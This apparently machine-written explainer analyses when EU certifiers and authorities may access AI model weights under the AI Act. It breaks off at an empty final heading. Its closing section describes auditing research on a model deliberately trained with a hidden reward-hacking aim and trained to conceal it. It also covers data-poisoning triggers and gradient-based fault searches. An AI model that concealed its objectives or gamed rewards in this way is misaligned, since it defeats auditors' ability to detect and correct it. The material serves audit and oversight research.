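# Model weights or documents: what EU conformity assessment of high-risk AI requires

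## How the EU checks high-risk AI, and what access to a model means

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a company shows that a product meets EU legal requirements before it goes on sale. Makers of toys, lifts and pacemakers have gone through it for decades. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It extends the procedure to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides on loans, systems that identify people at a distance by their bodily features, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

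Suppose a certifier has to decide whether a face-recognition system complies. The maker has sent a thick file on the design, the training data and the test results, but refuses to let the certifier examine the model itself, the trained core of the system. Is the file enough? Everything in it comes from the maker, so the certifier has reason to want to examine the model. But the maker also has reason to refuse, because the model took months and a great deal of money to train, fits on a few disks, and can be run by anyone with a copy.

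### Requirements, standards and the CE marking

Under EU product law, legislators write general requirements, which for high-risk AI cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Standards bodies turn these into technical specifications. The maker checks the product against the requirements, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product or its papers. By doing so, the maker takes responsibility for compliance. For many products, no outsider checks anything before they are sold. For other products, the law also requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation (often a commercial testing company) that a member state has designated for this work. Public market surveillance authorities check products once they are on the market.

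In the AI Act, the maker of an AI system is its "provider". A company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name is also a provider, according to the full definition in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, an unofficial annotated copy of the law. The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a grid operator, is the "deployer".

A provider of a high-risk system must have two things ready for assessment. One is a quality management system: written procedures for design, testing, data handling and monitoring, which concern the company more than any particular model. The other is the technical documentation, the thick file of the example. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page has the minimum contents, which include:

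- the system's purpose and version, the hardware it runs on, and the instructions for the deployer;
- the steps of development, including any pre-trained models from other companies;
- the general logic, the main design choices and what the system optimises for;
- the architecture, and the computing resources used in training and testing;
- the training data, with their origin, selection, labelling and cleaning;
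- the testing procedures and metrics, with test logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- accuracy for particular groups of people, known limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes;
- the measures for human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management and monitoring after sale;
- the harmonised standards applied or, failing those, the provider's own solutions.

A provider who completes this list honestly reveals a lot about how the system works. But the list doesn't include the source code or the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The nearest item is a description of "the relevance of the different parameters", which a provider can write without disclosing their values. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. For AI inside a regulated product, the provider draws up one file covering both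 the AI Act and the product law, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page.

### Who assesses what

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, from biometrics to the courts, and the European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the assessment route for each. A separate route covers products already regulated by the other EU laws listed in Section A of Annex I. The current wording for this route comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

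| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses (points 2 to 8), including critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and justice | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
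| AI in products under other EU law (Annex I, Section A), such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

(Common specifications are rules that the Commission can adopt itself where standards are missing.)

The middle row covers most of Annex III, where no outside certifier is involved. The provider follows "internal control", as described on Mishcon de Reya's page *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the design and development process matches that documentation. Nobody has to ask for the weights, because the assessor and the provider are the same company. The Commission can bring these uses under notified bodies later, but it must first consider how well internal control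 has worked and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

So the dispute over access to the model concerns the cases in the other two rows. In both, the Act's Annex VII governs what a notified body may demand, and allows access to the model only as a last resort. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Where one company or group makes both a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks and that others build systems on) and the system on top of it, the European Union has made the AI Office, a department of the Commission, responsible for any third-party assessment. The Commission then delegates the work to notified bodies. This arrangement excludes regulated products and critical infrastructure, so it applies mainly to biometrics.

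A medical device that contains AI goes through the procedure in medical device law, with the AI Act's requirements and a check of the quality management system added. If a system is both a regulated product and an Annex III use, it follows the product route. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. In July 2026, the amendment moved machinery out of this group and into Section B of Annex I, where the AI requirements are set through the product's own law. The Commission now has to write them into the Machinery Regulation in time for August 2028.

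The amendment introduced a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess, by type of use (such as remote biometric identification) and by technology (such as image processing or generative AI). Bodies that already certify products under the older laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In the meantime, they may assess high-risk AI if they have shown that they meet certain criteria in the Act.

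As of December 2026, no provider has had to pass one of these assessments. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them, largely because the standards were late. Many existing systems will be exempt for longer, because a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a given type and model before the start date can keep selling that model without an assessment until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

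### The state of the standards

A harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". The presumption applies only once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has published a reference to the standard, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

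There is one so far. On 21 October 2026 the Parliament's research service, in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, counted a single harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. This is EN 18286, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had published in July, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced. The legal effect came three months later. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates it to 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement of 19 October. (The well-known international standard ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is no substitute. The European Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the Act.)

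The other standards have repeatedly missed their deadlines. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their technical boards adopted measures in October 2025 aimed at making the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. At least one will miss that date too, since the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft on cybersecurity, gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. If the Commission then takes as long as it did over EN 18286, the reference would appear around April 2027, well before the December start date.

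This timetable determines how often certifiers will have to deal with closed models. EN 18286 covers how a company organises itself, most of which an auditor can check from procedures and records. It does not cover requirements for the AI system, such as accuracy or human oversight. Under the standards in force now, a maker of face-recognition software could not use internal control, which is self-assessment, and would have to go to a notified body. Once the references to the remaining standards are published, the same maker could apply those standards and assess itself. Nobody outside the company would then examine even the file before the sale.

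### What weights are

A very small model shows what the certifier is asking for. A bank wants to flag loan applicants who may default, and its model uses two inputs, the number of payments an applicant missed last year and the number of years the applicant has lived at the same address:

score = 0.5 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years at address)

The system flags anyone with a score above 1. An applicant with three missed payments and two years at the address scores 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and is flagged. With eight years at the address, the same applicant would score 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and would not be flagged.

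The weights are 0.5 and −0.1. A training procedure, not a programmer, set them by adjusting them until the scores fitted the bank's records of past loans. The source code is the program that multiplies, adds and compares the result with 1. Retraining on newer records might change the weights to 0.4 and −0.2, and the same program would then flag different people. A large language model works on the same principle, but it has billions of weights in many layers, and no single weight has a meaning as plain as "a missed payment adds half a point".

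### Kinds of access

A certifier who has only *documents* relies on the provider's description of the model. For the bank's model, the provider might write that the score depends mainly on payment history and less on length of residence. That description is fair, but a reader might still not realise that ten years at one address cancel out two missed payments.

*Data* access means access to the training and test records themselves. The certifier can count who is in them, rerun the provider's statistics, and notice, for example, that hardly anyone in them has lived at one address for more than 40 years.

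*Black-box* access lets a certifier only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. The certifier can still learn a lot this way without seeing the model's weights. For example, tests with made-up applicants might show that the flag disappears at five years of residence for applicants with three missed payments, and at ten years for those with four. The additional missed payment therefore counts as much as five years of residence.

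*Partial internal* access adds some of the information behind the output. In this example, the certifier would see the score of 1.3 instead of only a flag, and could then work out both weights exactly from three well-chosen inputs. For a large model, it may mean seeing the probabilities behind an answer, the activity of some layers, or the results of calculations that the provider runs at the certifier's request.

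*White-box* access is the ability to inspect a model's weights and run computations on them. For the two-weight model, it reveals nothing that patient testing would miss. Suppose the model has a third weight, 6, which takes effect only above 40 years at the same address. A pensioner with 41 years there and no missed payments scores 6 − 4.1 = 1.9 and gets a flag. A tester whose sample stops at 40 years will miss the problem, and the file may not mention it if the provider never noticed it. Anyone who inspects the model will see a third weight that the file doesn't describe. In a model with billions of weights, nobody can find such a weight by reading through them, so the certifier needs tools that trace which inputs or internal signals drive a result. Experiments are needed to establish how much more those tools find than ordinary testing.

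Access to *source code* is separate from this scale, because a certifier could have all of the code and none of the weights, or the reverse. The code can show how the system cleans its inputs, where the threshold is set and how the model was trained, but without the weights it doesn't show what the model learned.

### Inspecting the weights and holding a copy

White-box access does not require the provider to hand over a copy of the weights, though providers who object to it often have this in mind. The certifier's staff can run their tests on the provider's premises, or through a remote connection to the provider's machines, and take away only the results. The provider keeps control of the weights and can log every operation. However, the certifier has to rely on the provider's equipment, has limited time, and shows the provider exactly which tests it runs. It also needs some assurance that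 the model on the machine is the one on sale. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any of them does, can help with that.

A certifier with its own copy of the model can test in private, repeat a test a year later and compare the old version with the new one. It also becomes a target for theft, and a thief could run the model without paying or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A supervised inspection would probably be enough for most questions in a conformity assessment, because the answers depend on which computations the certifier can run, not on where the machine is.

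Sometimes the provider doesn't have the model's weights. A company may build a triage tool on another firm's model that it can access only over the internet. Article 25 of the Act, as amended in 2026, requires the two firms to specify in a written agreement the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply. The agreement determines whether this includes access to the weights. A certifier who wants to examine them would have to get access from the other firm, which did not apply for certification.

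## The AI Act's rule on when a certifier may see the model

A certifier assessing a face-recognition system has a legal right to ask for the model itself, but only late in the procedure. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, the online text of the annex on third-party assessment, sets out the order of steps. The certifier, called a notified body, first examines the company's procedures, then the technical documentation and the data, and can then demand more tests. It may ask for the model only if none of these steps has shown whether the system complies. The 2026 amendment did not change the annex.

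### What a notified body may examine, and in what order

Point 3 of the annex concerns the quality management system. The provider's application includes a list of every AI system the procedures cover, the technical documentation for each, the written procedures, and a declaration that no other notified body has received the same application. The notified body decides whether the procedures meet the Act's requirements and gives its reasons. The provider must then report any planned change to the procedures or the list. Nobody has to run the model at this stage. An auditor can find out whether the company has a rule for testing new versions, who signs the test reports, and whether staff followed the rule for the last release.

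The provider then makes a second application, for the particular system it wants to sell. Under point 4.3, the notified body examines the technical documentation and gets "full access" to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for its tasks. The provider can give this access remotely, with security safeguards. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines training data as data used to fit the system's "learnable parameters", which are the weights. Developers use validation data to tune the settings that the system doesn't learn, and testing data to confirm its performance independently before sale.

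This is a strong right, because the notified body doesn't have to try anything else first. The training set of a face-recognition system may contain millions of photographs of real people, and the company may guard it as closely as the model, yet the notified body can examine all of it before it can ask for the weights. A likely reason is that the Act sets no requirements for weights as such, but does set requirements for the data, such as checks for bias, and compliance with these is hard to verify without looking at the data.

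Under point 4.4, the notified body may require the provider to supply further evidence or carry out further tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests". It needs a working system to do that, so black-box access is part of the normal procedure.

Point 4.4 may cover more than that, because the annex doesn't define "further evidence". A certifier could ask the provider to calculate from the weights which parts of a photograph most influence a match, and to send the results. This doesn't seem to get around the stricter conditions for seeing the model, because the provider would keep control of the weights and the certifier would never inspect them. However, the certifier would have to trust the provider's calculation.

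Point 4.5 then lets the notified body see the system's "training and trained models", together with the "relevant parameters". "Training models" could mean versions of the model saved during training, or the drafters may have meant the training process. The word "relevant" matters more in practice. Suppose a face-recognition product uses one network to find faces in a picture and another to turn each face into a list of numbers for comparison. If the notified body's doubts concern mistaken matches, it may need only the second network. But nobody can tell in advance which of that network's millions of weights matter, so the notified body would probably need all of them.

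The notified body's work continues after it issues a certificate. Under point 4.7, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, which will often include retraining. Under point 5, the body audits the provider periodically, may enter the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may run additional tests on certified systems. The provider must also share "all necessary information". The body might cite that phrase to request the weights, but the provider could reply that such a general phrase shouldn't override the specific conditions for them in point 4.5.

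### The conditions for seeing the model

Under point 4.5, access must be necessary to assess the system against the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A general wish to understand how the system works is not enough. The 2026 amendment removes one possible ground for access in some cases. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment, a system automatically counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, and fulfils certain conditions in that law. A certifier could hardly argue that it needs the weights of such a system to check cybersecurity.

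The hardest condition to meet is that the certifier must have exhausted "all other reasonable means" and found them insufficient. For example, a certifier that suspects a face-recognition system often misidentifies older women in poor light can test it on suitable photographs. If the error rate is too high, the certifier can refuse the certificate without seeing the weights, and if it is acceptable, there is little reason left to ask for them. The certifier needs the weights only when testing cannot settle the question.

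A hidden trigger is probably the best example. The Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change how the model behaves. They might make the system match anyone wearing glasses with a certain pattern to the same passport photograph. A tester who doesn't know the pattern could try thousands of faces without finding the fault, just as the tester of the bank's model in the previous section missed the weight that took effect only above 40 years.

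The provider could answer that the Act requires measures against poisoning, not proof that no trigger exists, and that its documents describe those measures. This answer is good if the provider can show where each photograph came from, but much weaker if it collected the photographs from the internet without checking them.

What counts as "reasonable" is unclear. A certifier presumably doesn't have to spend years on tests before it may ask to see the model, but the annex sets no limit on cost or time. The amendment obliges the Commission to publish guidelines by August 2027 on avoiding duplication between the AI Act and product law, but those guidelines don't have to address this threshold.

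The certifier must also make a reasoned request. The annex doesn't prescribe its contents, but a convincing one would name the requirement in doubt, list the tests already done, explain why they were not enough, and specify the part of the model the certifier wants to examine. Finally, access is subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

The notified body, a company that the provider chooses and pays, is the first to judge whether the conditions for access are met. A body known for asking for weights might lose customers to one that seldom does, so notified bodies may not use this power even when the conditions are met.

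### What happens if the provider refuses

A provider that refuses access may not get a certificate, though Annex VII contains no fine for refusing. Under point 4.6, the notified body issues a certificate if the system "is in conformity", and must refuse, with detailed reasons, if it is not. The annex has no separate outcome for a system whose conformity remains uncertain, so a body that has explained why it can't reach a conclusion without the model has no basis for issuing the certificate.

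A provider that needs the certificate and sells the system without it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for larger companies and the lower figure for smaller ones. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, such as a doctored model, risks up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so openly refusing the request is legally safer.

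The provider can appeal, because the Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. It can also offer more tests or change the system to remove the doubt. If the problem is the training data, point 4.6 requires the provider to retrain the system before applying again. The provider may also try another notified body, but it may not have the same application open with both. Notified bodies must tell each other about certificates they have refused, so the second body would know about a refusal. But if the provider withdraws before the first body decides, there is no refusal to report.

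Some providers can't give a certifier access to the model because another company holds the weights, so they depend on their agreement with that supplier under Article 25. A maker of biometric systems that qualifies for self-assessment and chooses it won't be asked for access.

### How "source code" became "trained models"

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 would have given notified bodies access to the "source code" if access was necessary and they made a reasoned request. This provision did not mention models or parameters. The Commission proposed the same rule for market surveillance authorities, which check systems after sale. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the Commission's text side by side with the Parliament's amendments of June 2023.

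The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022. It kept the term "source code" but made access a last resort. The Parliament also wanted access to be a last resort, but replaced the source code with the models and their parameters for both kinds of assessor. The final Act combines the two positions.

| Text | What certifiers may see | What authorities may see after sale | Other checks must first be |
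|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Source code | Source code | No such condition |
| Council, December 2022 | Source code | Source code | Exhausted or insufficient |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Models and relevant parameters | Models and relevant parameters | Exhausted and insufficient |
| Final Act, 2024 | Models and relevant parameters | Source code | Certifiers: exhausted and insufficient; authorities: exhausted or insufficient |

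As a result, private certifiers, but not public authorities, have an explicit right to see trained models. There is no obvious good reason for this difference, but the timing of the negotiations may explain it. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 25 September to the member states' representatives, lists the articles that the negotiators had prepared for political confirmation, including those on market surveillance but not Annex VII. The negotiators probably settled the two provisions at different times and never aligned them.

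The Parliament's wording gave certifiers access to the model's weights, which reveal more than the code the Commission had proposed, since code alone doesn't show what a model has learned. But it also removed the explicit right to the code. Suppose a face-recognition program darkens photographs before passing them to the network, and this causes errors for people with dark skin. The fault is in the code, which the certifier would have to request as "further evidence" under point 4.4.

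The final text also omits the Parliament's requirement for technical and organisational measures to protect trade secrets during such access. Providers worried about giving a certifier their model must therefore rely on the Act's general confidentiality rules.

### AI inside regulated products

A medical device or a lift that contains high-risk AI follows the assessment procedure of its own product law. Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds parts of Annex VII to that procedure, and the 2026 amendment extended the list of parts that apply.

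The change filled a gap described in detail in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of certifiers. The paper maps the procedures in each product law. The old Article 43(3) carried over the rules on data, tests and the model (points 4.3 to 4.5) and point 4.6's paragraph on retraining, but not the examination of the quality management system. Many product laws also allow procedures without such an examination, such as examining one specimen of a product or checking each finished unit. Under these procedures, the certifier could check the data and tests for the particular system, but nobody outside the company had to audit its general procedures for developing AI.

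The new version requires an assessment of the quality management system and adds points 3 and 5. A notified body assessing AI in a lift must therefore check the developer's procedures and carry out periodic audits. The notified body still has the right to see the model under the conditions in point 4.5.

If the product law lets a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards do without a notified body, nobody can use the right before the sale to see the model. The AI Act also classifies a product as high-risk only if its product law requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues point to custom-made medical devices, most of which need no such assessment, even when a comparable mass-produced device would.

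The amendment also lets the Commission exempt products from individual AI Act requirements where the products' own law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A certifier may see the model only to check the AI Act's requirements, so each exemption removes a possible reason to ask for access.

Certifiers may also lack the competence to assess a model. For assessments under Annex VII, the association of European accreditation bodies recommends a standard for organisations that certify products. According to Jacobs and colleagues, for some procedures in product law it instead recommends the standard for auditors of management systems, with product knowledge as an extra requirement. Someone who has spent a career auditing procedures may be entitled to see a neural network but not know how to assess it.

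Most of the AI Act, including Article 43 and Annex VII, does not apply to machinery, because the Machinery Regulation is now listed in Section B of Annex I. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the AI requirements that the Commission has to add to that regulation must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, accuracy, quality management and incident reporting. The list doesn't include the assessment procedure. The Commission's mandate is to add health and safety requirements, so the Commission probably could not use it to give certifiers a right to see models.

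So a camera system that stops a lift door from closing on someone could fall under point 4.5, while the same system on a robot arm would not. The robot arm may still need a third-party assessment, because the Machinery Regulation requires one for safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. That regulation also lets national authorities request a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance, but it gives certifiers no equivalent of point 4.5.

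### What supervisors may see after the sale

Once a system is on the market, Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their tasks. Paragraph 13 gives them access to the source code on a reasoned request, if this is necessary to assess conformity and if testing and checks based on the data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". The word "or" makes this condition slightly easier to satisfy than the certifier's, because an authority that can explain why further tests would not help doesn't have to carry them out first.

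Market surveillance authorities' powers under Article 74 matter most for systems that their own makers have assessed, since the authority may be the first outsider to check them. Where the authority also acts as the notified body, as with biometric systems for the police, it can use Annex VII before the sale and Article 74 afterwards. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, but have no right of their own to see the code or the model.

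The AI Office has the widest powers, but only over certain systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Article 75a, added by the 2026 amendment, gives it all the powers of a market surveillance authority. Paragraph 6 also allows it to order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems".

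The paragraph doesn't mention weights, and a company might offer only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. But the model is part of the system, and the power adds to the existing access to source code, so it would be strange for the power to cover less. The paragraph also doesn't require the Office to exhaust every other method first, though the Office would still have to act proportionately.

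During an inspection, the Office may also examine data on any storage medium and take copies. This would seem to include a file of model weights if it is relevant to the investigation. A company that disobeys an order for access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For some other failures, such as refusing to submit to an investigation, the Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

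### Whether "source code" includes the weights

For market surveillance authorities outside the AI Office, access to the model depends on what "source code" means in Article 74(13). No court has had to decide this yet, because most of the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

On the narrow reading, "source code" means the program that people write and excludes weights, which are numbers that training produces. Software developers use the words this way. The Act also uses another term for weights. Its rules on open-source general-purpose models refer to "parameters, including the weights", and Annex VII refers to models and parameters. The drafting history supports this reading too. The Parliament proposed replacing "source code" with models and parameters in the article on supervisors, which would have been pointless if lawmakers had thought the terms meant the same. The final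 text doesn't include that change.

The broad reading starts from the provision's purpose, which is to let an authority look inside a system when documents and tests don't give an answer. In a modern AI system, the code may be a short program that loads the weights and multiplies them by the inputs, so access to the code alone would rarely give the answer either. The Act's wording is also inconsistent. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model through "technical means and tools, including source code", as if code were one way to reach the model. It would also be odd for a public authority to have weaker powers than a private certifier.

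The narrow reading, under which weights are not source code, fits the text better, but a provider that relies on it may not gain much. Article 74 preserves authorities' powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. That law lets them demand data and information on the technical aspects of a product, including access to embedded software, when they need it to assess compliance. If weights are not source code, the special protection for source code doesn't cover them, so an authority could request them under this general power without first exhausting other methods.

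The provider would reply that lawmakers can't have meant to protect source code more strictly than weights, which are usually more valuable. That is reasonable, but it suggests that Article 74(13) covers weights after all. A provider would struggle to argue both that weights are too different from source code to be disclosed under that provision and that they are similar enough to be protected by it. An authority that has tried everything else could cite both provisions and would have a good chance of success.

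### Trade secrets

Weights that a company keeps confidential are normally a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information qualifies if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Point 4.5 makes access to the model "subject to" this law, and a provider might read that as a right to refuse access.

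A provider can't refuse access just because the model is a trade secret. The Trade Secrets Directive treats acquiring a trade secret as lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it, and point 4.5 is such a law. If secrecy were a sufficient reason to refuse, point 4.5 would apply only to models that anyone can download. Trade-secret law does affect how the certifier gets access and what it does with the information afterwards. For example, a provider could reasonably insist on an inspection on its own premises if the certifier can do the necessary work there.

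Article 78 requires notified bodies, authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, "including source code". Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. The article names notified bodies in the duty of confidentiality, but imposes the cybersecurity and deletion duties on "authorities". Most notified bodies are private companies, so it is uncertain whether those two duties apply to them. A careful provider would include both in its contract with the certifier.

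In February 2025, the Court of Justice dealt with a related conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, and the agency cited trade secrecy. The case concerned her right under data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

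The Court ruled that the agency had to explain, in terms she could understand, which of her data it had used and how. Sending her a complex formula, such as an algorithm, would not be enough. If the agency believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the interests on both sides. National law could not have a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

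Providers and certifiers can both cite this judgment. A provider can point out that the Court required an explanation, not the algorithm. But the Court was considering a consumer who needs to understand a decision, and a certifier with the right staff and tools can learn things from a model that no explanation contains. The ruling on secrecy helps the certifier more, because it shows that a company can't settle the matter by calling something a trade secret. Even so, the Court entrusted the secrets to public authorities and judges. It did not consider commercial certifiers, which providers have more reason to worry about because they may also work for competitors.

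### The legal answer

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body can certify a high-risk system on the basis of documents, data and tests, and must try these before it asks for access to the model's weights. If they leave a real doubt about compliance, it may demand access, and a provider that refuses can't expect a certificate. Most uses in Annex III don't involve a notified body, so no outsider can demand the weights before the system is sold. After the sale, the AI Office can probably order access to the weights of systems it supervises, and national authorities have a good but untested argument that they can do the same.

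## An auditing experiment with and without access to the weights

A certifier that asks for a model's weights has to explain why other tests were not enough. Experiments can test whether the weights would then reveal anything new. The best-known experiment is an "auditing game" that Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to have a hidden aim and asked teams of people to find it.

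### The 2025 auditing game

The concealed aim was a form of reward hacking. Developers train language models partly by grading their answers automatically, and a reward-hacking model produces whatever earns a high grade, whether or not it helps the user. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a later study, reused the game with a version of the model Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits. It put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. A tester might quickly notice any of these habits without seeing what connected them. The researchers had also trained the model not to reveal its aim.

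*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access failed.

This result does not show how much the weights helped, because the researchers granted them together with the training data, which might have been enough on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues, who took the idea from Marks and colleagues, plant a behaviour by training a model on documents that describe it. An auditor who receives such documents may only need to search them for "chocolate". Only one team worked without the extra access, so its failure may have had as much to do with its members as with the access they lacked.

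For EU purposes, the most important comparison is between a team that has the training data and can query the model and a team that also has the weights, because a notified body gets the training data before it can ask for the weights. Goyal and colleagues leave weights and training data to future work, and none of the other follow-ups discussed below makes this comparison either.

### The 2024 argument for looking inside

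The game seemed to confirm what Casper, Kolt and colleagues had argued a year earlier in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, and some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google had told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

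They start from the premise that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A certifier who tries 3,000 random photographs on a face-recognition system has about a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one photograph in 1,000. (The chance of missing it every time is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.) If the fault affects one photograph in ten million, the certifier needs about 30 million photographs for the same chance of catching it.

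With the weights, the certifier can search for faults instead of waiting to come across them. A black-and-white photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 40,000 brightness values. A program can use the weights to calculate, all at once, how a slight change in each value would raise or lower the match score. These 40,000 numbers are called the gradient. The program then changes every pixel a little in the most harmful direction and repeats the calculation until the system makes a mistake. Without the weights, a tester can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, but this takes about 40,000 queries per step and works only if the system returns its score. The tester can also use shortcuts, such as preparing the altered photograph on a similar public model and then trying it on the target, but the two models may not share a weakness.

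This part of the case for access to the weights is strongest for Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. How much that access matters depends on what the provider claims. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the example of a classifier that should stay accurate when a specified amount of noise is added to its images. A certifier can check that without the weights, by adding the noise and counting the errors. But if the provider claims that no small change to a photograph will produce a false match, failing to find one by random search is weak evidence. Failing to find one with a search guided by the gradient, computed from the weights, is much better evidence, though still not proof.

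Casper and colleagues also argue for white-box access because it lets auditors study what a model represents internally and train it further to see whether abilities that its developer tried to remove come back. They want auditors to have documents, code and data in addition to access to the model, because these help auditors decide what to test and trace a fault to its cause. They do not insist that auditors hold a copy of the weights, since a well-designed connection to the developer's machines could let auditors run nearly all the same analyses.

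### Reading a concept from internal activity

The simplest way to study what a model represents is a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from the model's internal activity. Between the input and the output, a neural network calculates lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Suppose a CV-sorting system never receives the applicant's sex, and an assessor wants to know whether the model works it out anyway. (For hiring systems, the assessor is normally the provider itself.)

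The assessor runs CVs from known men and women through the model and records the activations. A real model has thousands of activations, but this example uses two. If the women's CVs average (2, 5) and the men's average (4, 1), subtracting the men's average from the women's gives (−2, 4), the direction from a typical man's CV to a typical woman's. To score a new CV, the assessor multiplies its first activation by −2 and its second by 4, then adds the results. The women's average scores 16 and the men's −4, so the halfway point is 6. A CV with activations (2.5, 4) scores −5 + 16 = 11, which is above 6, so the probe classifies it as a woman's.

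If the probe correctly identifies the applicant's sex in 95% of CVs not used to build it, the model's activations carry information about sex, perhaps picked up from hobbies or career breaks. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. To check, the assessor can shift the activations for a woman's CV by (2, −4), let the network finish its calculation and see whether her ranking improves.

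Such a finding would be relevant to Article 10, which requires providers to examine their data for bias, and to Article 9, on risk management. A provider whose file says that deleting the "sex" field removed the risk of discrimination would have to reassess that risk. The finding would not be a breach in itself, and the assessor could learn much the same without the weights by changing the details in a CV that suggest the applicant's sex and comparing the rankings. With the probe, however, the assessor doesn't have to guess which details matter.

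A probe that finds nothing can also be informative. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. They argue that if no classifier can tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations. The same would apply to sex in the CV example, provided the assessor has shown that the probe can detect the concept in a model known to contain it.

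### Internal tools against good questions

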